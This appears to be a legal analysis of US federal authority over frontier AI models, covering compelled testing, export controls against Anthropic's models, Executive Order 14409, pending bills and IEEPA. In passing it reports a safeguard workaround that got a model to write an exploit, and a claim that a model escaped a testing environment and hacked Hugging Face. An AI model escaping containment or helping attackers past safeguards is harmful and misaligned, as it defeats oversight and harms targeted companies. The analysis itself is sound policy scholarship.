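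BIS can survey only the developers it knows about, which is why the proposed rule required developers to come forward. A secretive company might not comply, and BIS would then need other evidence, such as a large purchase of chips.

Officials would also depend heavily on what the company chose to find out. Biden's order required developers to report the results of their red-team tests but did not require them to run any. A company that never checked whether its model could help make a bioweapon could truthfully reply that it had no results.

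The answers are also difficult to check. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, and section 705 lets officials inspect a company's premises and question its engineers under oath. An inspector could count the chips in a data center or compare a report with the company's internal documents. But if a test was badly designed, officials could confirm that the company reported it accurately and still not know what the model can do.

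Section 705 also gives officials no power to act on what they learn. If a developer reported that its model could break into power companies' networks, BIS could ask follow-up questions, but it would need authority from another statute to order the developer to stop training, delay the release or improve its security. If the developer had asked for confidentiality, BIS could not warn the power companies unless the government first determined that keeping the information secret was against the interest of the national defense.

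## Can any federal agency require a model to be tested before release?

No federal agency has a general power to require that AI models be tested before release. The Commerce Department can use its section 705 survey power to make a developer hand over the results of tests it has already run. The department would need more authority to make a developer run a new test, and more still to keep a model off the market until it passed. Congress has given agencies those stronger powers over drugs, aircraft, reactors and chemicals, but not over AI models in general.

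### Why a power to ask questions stops short of testing

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) covers information, records, inspections and sworn testimony. That includes existing red-team scores and an engineer's email about them. A test that nobody has run fits less well, because the developer would first have to create the information.

The government could reply that surveys always make companies work something out. A manufacturer may never have counted its foreign suppliers until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked. A model's capabilities are also facts about it, even if no one has measured them. But a serious test of whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon may take specialists weeks, and a judge would probably distinguish looking up an answer from running an experiment to find one.

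Officials could also try to test the model themselves, since section 705 allows inspections of property and model weights are the developer's property. Ball and Frazier doubt that the DPA allows this. They describe Title VII, which contains section 705, as a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help officials administer the rest of the act, and they think compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly anywhere in it. The developer could also turn inspectors away until they had a warrant, which the Supreme Court required for safety inspections of ordinary workplaces in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978).

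Even a successful inspection would not delay a release, because section 705 gives officials no power to act on what they learn.

The Federal Trade Commission has some influence over testing, but only at companies that deal with the public. It expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, so a developer that advertises its model as safe for children needs evidence. When the FTC settles a deception case, it can also make the company pay for regular outside assessments, as it has in several privacy cases. A developer can avoid both requirements by making no safety claims and breaking no consumer law.

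### What an approval statute looks like

In the Toxic Substances Control Act, Congress wrote separate provisions for reporting, testing and risk review before manufacture. Section 8 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) require chemical companies to report what they know or can reasonably find out. Section 4 lets the EPA require them to run tests. Section 5, since a 2016 amendment, bars them from manufacturing a new chemical until the EPA has assessed its risks. Congress would hardly have needed section 4 if a power to demand reports included a power to demand tests.

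The laws on drugs, aircraft and reactors all prohibit something until an agency approves it:

| Product | What is illegal without approval | What the agency must find |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | Shipping it across state lines | It is safe, and adequate clinical studies show that it works |
| Civil aircraft | Flying it in air commerce | It matches an approved design and is safe to operate |
| Nuclear reactor | Possessing or using it | It gives the public adequate protection |

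These statutes also settle matters that an agency would struggle to settle alone, such as who runs the tests and how a company can appeal. The Federal Aviation Administration can run any test it considers necessary for safety or require the manufacturer to run it. A drug company can appeal to a federal court if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses to approve its drug. No federal statute sets a standard for an acceptably safe AI model or gives a developer a way to appeal a refusal.

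Congress gave the FDA this power in stages. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Its maker had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required such a test. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the medicine contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it after a waiting period if the FDA did not object. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to wait for the FDA's approval.

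Some products must meet federal safety standards but don't need approval before sale. Carmakers, for example, certify their own vehicles, and the government checks some of them later and can order recalls. A similar system for AI would be much less burdensome than drug approval, but it would still need a statute to make the standards binding.

A few AI products need approval because of the purpose they are sold for. Software intended to diagnose a disease is generally a medical device, and the FDA may have to clear it before sale. A general-purpose chatbot that can read X-rays well usually does not need clearance if its developer does not market it for that purpose. As a result, the FDA reviews some narrow medical programs much more closely than anyone is required to review a frontier model.

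### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the Commerce Department, has no power to regulate developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Congress directed in 2020 to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and continued the testing.

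In May 2026, Ball and Frazier proposed building on these agreements with a testing period of two or three weeks before a general release. They thought developers would accept this to avoid bad press if a model that had skipped federal testing later caused a wave of cyberattacks. A short period with a fixed end would also be better for developers than a compulsory review.

The proposal would let the government respond to a bad test result without restricting the model. CAISI would pass its findings to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If CISA's director concluded that a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, the agency could use its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help hospitals, local governments and companies find and fix their weaknesses. This would reduce the harm from cyberattacks if a dangerous model were released, but the developer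 would still decide when to release it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, four weeks after Ball and Frazier's article appeared. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites no statute as the basis for its testing system. It did not need one because it only invites companies to cooperate.

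The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order itself does not define the term, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Developers can't look up the threshold, but they can ask the government whether a model meets it. Because the benchmark covers only cyber skills, a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

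The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for testing covered models. Under the order, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. If the partners have the model for a few weeks before its public release, the government may get access well over a month before the public does.

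Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using section 3 to create a licensing system, but another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. So the Commerce Department did not violate the order when it used export controls against Anthropic's models ten days later. A developer could not have sued to enforce section 3(c) anyway, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

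The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. That month, a group of senators asked which legal authorities the administration planned to use to restrict models and which officials would decide (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos.

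### The release of GPT-5.6

The government influenced a major release before the framework was finished. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had shown the government the model and its launch plans beforehand, limited the preview at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

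Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements.

This went further than Executive Order 14409, which describes early government access and a joint choice of partners but not officials deciding when the public can have a model. OpenAI's account leaves out what the government learned in those 12 days, and whether it was still testing the model or giving others time to fix their software. A short delay would make sense as a head start for defenders, whatever the tests showed. But if officials were waiting for a satisfactory result, they were doing much the same job as a licensing agency.

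### Is the system still voluntary?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the government now runs a de facto licensing system. It sets the standard a model must meet, helps choose who gets early access and decides when the public can use the model. Developers could technically refuse, but they had just seen Anthropic lose the ability to offer two models after the export order. Conner sees that order as an implicit threat to every later frontier model, and says that experts across the political spectrum also describe the system as licensing.

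The secrecy makes this more worrying because, without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether it treats competing developers alike. Conner imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election but not the other's, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the President's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the public might never find out if one did.

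No statute makes it illegal to release an untested model. The administration describes the order as collaboration. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called it a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, IAPP reports. The Next Web read "voluntary" to mean that companies could decline without penalty, and OpenAI described what it received as a request. OpenAI also had its own reasons to agree, because a cautious launch would make it easier to defend itself if someone later used the model in an attack.

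Conner's evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing tests is weaker than the evidence that it can delay a release. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the export order against Anthropic came after researchers discovered that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic had not refused to let the government test them. No developer is publicly known to have turned down a request under the order, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

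A request can still be hard to refuse when the department making it has other powers. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and also issues export orders. A frontier developer with customers and staff from many countries would have to consider that power even if no official mentioned it. Testing is legally voluntary, but companies like OpenAI have less freedom to refuse in practice.

The label also affects how a developer can challenge a decision. A company refused a license can usually demand reasons and go to court, but one that agrees to a request has no refusal to appeal. Courts also generally review only agency actions with legal consequences. Informal approval may therefore give a developer less protection than the mandatory licensing that section 3(c) disclaims.

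The best precedent for challenging this kind of pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission could not ban books itself, but the Supreme Court treated its notices as an unconstitutional system of censorship because the distributors were not acting voluntarily. To use this argument, a developer would have to convince a court that releasing a model is speech and that officials had threatened it. A polite request might not count as a threat, even from an agency with a reputation for harsh measures.

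In early December 2026, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). No general federal statute requires developers to have such auditors, so a company could miss the deadline without breaking the law unless the administration can tie it to a contract or another existing power.

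### What the bills in Congress would add

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed laws that would fill parts of this gap. When Rep. Lieu's office announced a bill with Rep. Moran to require a shutdown mechanism in AI systems, it complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The sponsors were arguing for their own bill, but Commerce probably would not have chosen export law if it had a direct power to stop a release.

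Three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compared them on December 4, 2026:

| Proposal | Who would test | What a developer would need before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Not law |
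| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government approval | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the company | Compliance with federal safety standards | Discussion draft |

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four other sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities and risks before or when they deployed it. A violation could have cost up to $1 million a day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Commerce Department would also have licensed the outside organizations that checked the largest developers.

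The July bill was aimed at catastrophic risks, which the text in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines as those that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The July bill would also have overridden some new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that considered the bill promising. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not signed on to it.

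Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, December 3) comes closest to the way drugs are approved. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which supports Conner's description of the current system. The legal change would still be large, because releasing a model without approval would become illegal.

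The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Representative Maloy, alongside the Democrats Jacobs and Beyer. The outline its sponsors published on November 19 includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The later draft would have government evaluators test a model before the company deploys it, even internally.

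That matters because a model can do damage before its release. Lieu's office says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applied only at public release would not cover an escape during the developer's own tests. Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would take effect only after 18 months, so it might not help soon, although the emergency power would start almost immediately.

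The bills also differ on whether the government should do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. A short-staffed regulator under the MONITOR Act could delay harmless models for months or approve dangerous ones after a rushed review.

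Less is public about the American AI Security Act. Mills reports that it was introduced on September 18 and would impose mandatory requirements, unlike the voluntary system under Trump's order. A few days earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The American AI Security Act was not among the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues identified in December.

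None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Prospects may improve in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. In October, Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI legislation that include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

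### How much testing the government can compel

The government has clear authority to demand existing test results in a one-time survey. Its authority to run a developer's model during an inspection is contested, and the developer would have the better argument. It has no authority to issue a general order requiring new tests, or to keep a model off the market until it passes them.

The government may be able to require testing indirectly, by making it a contract term for companies that want federal business. Export controls may also let the government delay a particular release, but they apply only when there is a foreign recipient and do not create a general testing requirement.

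The test-case developer could decline every invitation under Executive Order 14409 without breaking the law. Even the MONITOR Act's approval requirement might not apply to it, because it keeps its model in-house. Of the three main proposals, the SAFE AI Act would address this developer most directly, because the act's tests would come before internal use.

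## Can export controls keep a model from being released?

Export controls are the only federal power the government has used to take a frontier model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law behind the order covers only what leaves the country or reaches a foreign national.

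### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department regulate exports of goods and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, ECRA has no expiry date.

The EAR cover "items", which can be physical goods, software or technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a good or a program. A blueprint for a chip is technology, and so is an engineer's explanation of how to make the chip.

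Exporting an item usually means sending it out of the United States, whether in a crate or by email. BIS also controls what happens afterwards, when a buyer abroad ships the item to another country or passes it to a new user in the same one. (The regulations call the last case an "in-country transfer", but the country is always a foreign one.)

An export can also happen entirely inside the United States. Under section 734.13 of the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco reads a company's controlled source code, the company has exported it to Canada. US citizens and green card holders are not foreign persons.

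Most items need no license for most destinations. BIS keeps a list of items that do, with a technical description of each. It also has end-use controls, which depend on who will use an item and for what, and apply even to unlisted items. One such control, section 744.22, requires a license for anything going to military intelligence services in China, Russia and several other countries.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security, earlier letters usually dealt with particular customers and often came before a public rule.

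The Export Administration Regulations do not cover software or technology that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction (section 734.7). So once a developer has posted a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody needs a license to send them abroad.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn.

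Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to send either model to any destination or release it to any foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

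Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. ECRA, at 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not describe the security problem in any detail. The company disagreed with the order but switched off both models that evening. Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On Monday Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department to negotiate.

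Lutnick first eased the order two weeks after it was issued. His June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

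Lutnick ended the remaining controls on June 30 in a post on X, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Miller reported that the post read, "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn." The withdrawal applied to both models and included deemed exports. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued existing work, but no federal agency could have ordered a developer to provide any of it. Anthropic made the offer while the government was deciding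 whether the company could sell its main product.

According to S&P Global (2026), a congressman asked BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler before a House committee in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward under Executive Order 14409, the voluntary testing order. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against developers who stay outside that process, and that the industry is now aware of them. Conner had described the June order as an implicit threat to other developers, and Kessler came close to stating that threat openly.

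### How serious was the flaw in Fable's safeguards?

The government says Fable 5 gave the public a way to use Mythos's hacking abilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos, the more advanced model. The former White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only when the company refused. Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. He said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risk, and when asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

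Anthropic described something much smaller, a technique that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all eight completed it, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7, which a Chinese company makes, was also among the eight, so Chinese military intelligence would have had little need for Fable to do this.

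Anthropic tested only what Amazon's researchers had produced, not what else a determined attacker might have got out of Fable with the same trick, which is presumably what worried officials. Anthropic published its evidence, but the government published none. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. On the public record, the flaw looks minor. Officials may have had good reason to want a few days to check it, but that does not explain why Fable was unavailable for more than two weeks.

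Some people suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order and said it proved the Pentagon right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever". His comments would have helped Anthropic argue in court that the order was retaliation. The government's best answer would have been that Lutnick, not Hegseth, signed the order, and that two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

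### Are model weights an item?

A model's weights fit export law better than anything else about it, and Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit". They are a file that someone can copy, email or steal, and whoever receives the file has the technology itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put model weights on its control list once. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on January 15, 2025, created entry 4E091 for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced its rescission. Rozenshtein gives an earlier date, writing that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office. BIS formally repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026 and confirms that BIS never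 enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the provisions removed.

The entry on weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not use it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as the first attempt to control an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the law firm traces that wording to at least 1996, so it was not written with these systems in mind.

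BIS still has the power to control weights, even though the entry was removed. It could write a new entry, send another letter, or use a temporary category for items it has not yet classified. Mayer Brown suggests the temporary category as a way to publish a common threshold for all developers.

A control on weights would affect a developer's foreign staff more than its customers, who never receive the weights. Rozenshtein warns that it could lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix a dangerous model. The company could object that the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code, and that weights resemble object code because nobody can read them. But BIS classed weights as technology in the 2025 rule, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving a foreign employee access to weights is probably a release of technology.

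The exclusion for published software creates a larger gap. Putting a model's weights online is the most irreversible way to release it, and once a developer has done that, the EAR no longer apply to the weights. BIS could try to act earlier by sending the developer a letter that requires a license before the weights are posted, since posting a file where foreigners can download it is a way of exporting it. The developer would reply that the exclusion exists to protect publication and that the order is a prior restraint on speech. BIS could also narrow the exclusion, which is its own regulation, as it has already done for some encryption software and for files that let people 3D-print guns.

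The exclusion gave Anthropic a weaker defense. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this defense plausible because the exclusion covers widely disseminated software, but Anthropic had disseminated only Fable's answers. It kept the software on its servers, and customers could not copy it or pass it on.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model stays on its server and only text crosses the border. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) describes what the user gets as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Lutnick treated that access as an export in his letter.

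BIS had taken the opposite position in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, telling companies that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this holds only if the users cannot download the software and do not receive any code, license key or controlled technology. An ordinary Fable customer meets these conditions. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

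Commerce could argue that AI models are different because of distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that people can also reverse-engineer source code from object code, and the EAR still do not treat sharing object code as a deemed export. Distillation also takes far more questions than a normal customer would ask, so it might justify a limit on bulk use, but it is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian programmer who uses the model normally.

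Another theory, which Rozenshtein raised, is that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. The EAR already control certain information for developing hacking tools. If Fable wrote a working exploit for a user in Moscow, Anthropic might well have exported controlled technology. This is the government's most promising argument, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. It would let BIS require Anthropic to stop foreign users from getting exploits, which the safeguards were already meant to do. A ban on every answer, including recipes and legal summaries, would make sense only if the safeguards were failing badly.

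Many members of Congress seem to think BIS needs a new law to control remote use. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add remote access to the activities ECRA covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, according to the summary on the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. That would clearly cover the user in Toronto, and apparently a Canadian in Chicago who uses a server in Virginia.

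The Senate version's sponsors said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator Dave McCormick's office, that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. The Senate had not passed either version when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. A judge would give the bill some weight but not much, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already has. The advisory opinions would hurt the government more, because BIS wrote them itself and companies relied on them for more than a decade.

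BIS also kept its position in November 2026, when it issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. The rule requires a license for the chips when an exporter knows that an overseas data center will serve such customers. The chips physically leave the United States or move between foreign owners, so BIS did not have to call remote use an export. That approach would not work for a model that never leaves an American server.

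### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

Section 744.22 applies to military intelligence in a short list of countries. Lutnick used it to require a license for every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent".

The government could defend this by pointing to the word "diversion". A Russian officer can open an account through a front company in Dubai or claim to be a student in Lisbon, and Anthropic would not know. If any foreign account could belong to a spy, requiring a license for all of them is one way to address that risk. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear some factual basis.

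But the same reasoning would apply to nearly any useful software, and it would make the list of countries pointless. The section also covers requiring a license for specific exports, a phrase that doesn't naturally describe all exports to everyone. A Russian officer could pretend to be American as easily as Portuguese, so the order's reasoning doesn't explain why it applies only to foreigners. A court would probably accept a license requirement for users in the listed countries, and perhaps for users in places where front companies are common. It would be less likely to accept one that covered a British engineer on Anthropic's staff.

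### Did Commerce need other agencies to agree?

In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked on what basis Commerce had skipped the process, if it had.

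Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. Kessler's account of the law is sound for section 744.22, which lets BIS notify a company on its own.

That answer is much weaker for section 4817. The provision allows interim controls, including a notice to a single company, but only for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. BIS named AI as a candidate in a 2018 request for comments, but asking for views on a whole field does not identify a technology. If the government never identified frontier models through that process, Lutnick could not properly rely on section 4817, and the order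 would depend on the military-intelligence rule alone.

In practice, skipping the review also meant that officials did not have to assess what Kimi K2.7 could do. The review requires them to consider how far other countries have developed the same technology and whether a control would be effective.

Because Legion dropped its lawsuit when access returned, no court has ruled on any of these questions.

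### What BIS could do to a purely domestic developer

The test-case developer has only American staff and keeps its model in-house, so it exports nothing. BIS could not use export controls to stop it from training a model or using one internally, however dangerous the model was. The developer could also sell access to Americans if it checked every customer's citizenship or residency status. Anthropic could not set up such a check on a Friday evening, but a company with months to prepare could. If the developer had one in place, an order like the one in June would cut off its foreign customers without stopping the domestic release.

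BIS would gain some authority if the company hired a foreign engineer, opened an office abroad or decided to publish its weights.

| What the developer does | BIS's authority to restrict it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends unpublished weights abroad | Clear | A file of software or technology crosses the border |
| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign employee in the US | Contested, but the government would probably win | Weights must count as technology and not as object code |
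| Posts weights for anyone to download | Contested | The exclusion for published software, and the First Amendment |
| Lets foreigners use a model on an American server | Contested, and the developer would probably win | BIS's own advisory opinions |
| Trains the model, or offers it only to Americans | None | There is no export |

No court has ruled on weights either, but the first grade does not depend on anything specific to AI. BIS has long licensed the export of software and technical data, and a developer would struggle to argue that a file of weights is neither. No entry on the control list has mentioned weights since November, so BIS would have to issue a new rule or a letter before it could restrict their export.

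Timing matters most when a developer wants to publish a model, because a letter that arrived after publication would be useless. People around the world would already have copies, and the exclusion would apply. BIS would have to learn of the plan in advance, but developers have no general duty to announce one. BIS could ask about it in a section 705 survey, as long as that power has not lapsed.

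## How far does IEEPA reach when the developer is American?

During a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President regulate almost any dealing in which a foreigner has an interest, including a subscription to an online service. Under IEEPA, the Commerce Department would not have needed its hardest argument of June 2026, that a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives an export. But IEEPA exempts "information", and it was never meant to cover business that is entirely domestic.

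### The three conditions

The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* sets three conditions for an order under IEEPA. The President must declare a national emergency over a particular threat. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The order must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

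Presidents meet the first condition easily. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* counted 79 emergency declarations under the National Emergencies Act by January 2024, about 70 of which invoked IEEPA. The IEEPA emergencies have lasted more than nine years on average, although the House committee behind the law wrote in 1977 that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief". A new threat needs a new declaration, but some old declarations are very broad. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, and in 2019 President Trump declared one over foreign technology suppliers.

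Whether the second condition is met depends on what officials are worried about. Chinese hackers using an American model would clearly be a threat with a foreign source, but the model escaping from its developer's data center in Texas would not. The order also has to "deal with" the foreign threat. In 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled against Trump's drug-trafficking tariffs partly because they did not deal directly with drug smuggling. In the same litigation, the government told the Supreme Court that judges cannot review an emergency declaration, and the Court did not settle that point.

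IEEPA's main protection for American developers is its requirement of a foreign interest. The law grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which President Franklin Roosevelt used in 1933 to close every bank in the country. The United States was not at war, and most of the transactions he stopped were domestic. Congress approved his action three days later and extended the act to peacetime emergencies. By 1977 Congress regretted the extension, so it limited the old act to wartime again and wrote IEEPA as a narrower replacement. The Senate committee's report said IEEPA would not include the power to "regulate purely domestic economic transactions."

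The Congressional Research Service found that, as of early 2024, no President had used IEEPA for a policy with mainly domestic effects. It also cited scholars who think a President probably could, because the world economy is so interconnected. That argument would make the third condition a very weak limit, since almost every American company has some foreign supplier or customer.

An IEEPA order can still apply to an American company, because the statute requires a foreign interest in the property, not a foreign owner. American banks must freeze the accounts of sanctioned foreigners, for example. Since 2001, some orders have also let the government designate Americans by name for sanctions. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a case about an Illinois charity, the Seventh Circuit held that a foreigner's beneficial interest is enough even if an American corporation legally owns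 the money. The Ninth Circuit observed in a similar case that a designation "completely shutters all domestic operations".

### What the President can order

Once the conditions are met, the President can take several kinds of action. Applied to AI, they might look like this:

- **Investigate:** make a developer report under oath on its foreign customers and investors.
- **Block:** freeze a foreign investor's shares, even before an investigation is finished.
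- **Regulate:** allow foreign sales only under a license with safety conditions.
- **Direct and compel:** order a data center to return or transfer a foreign customer's assets.
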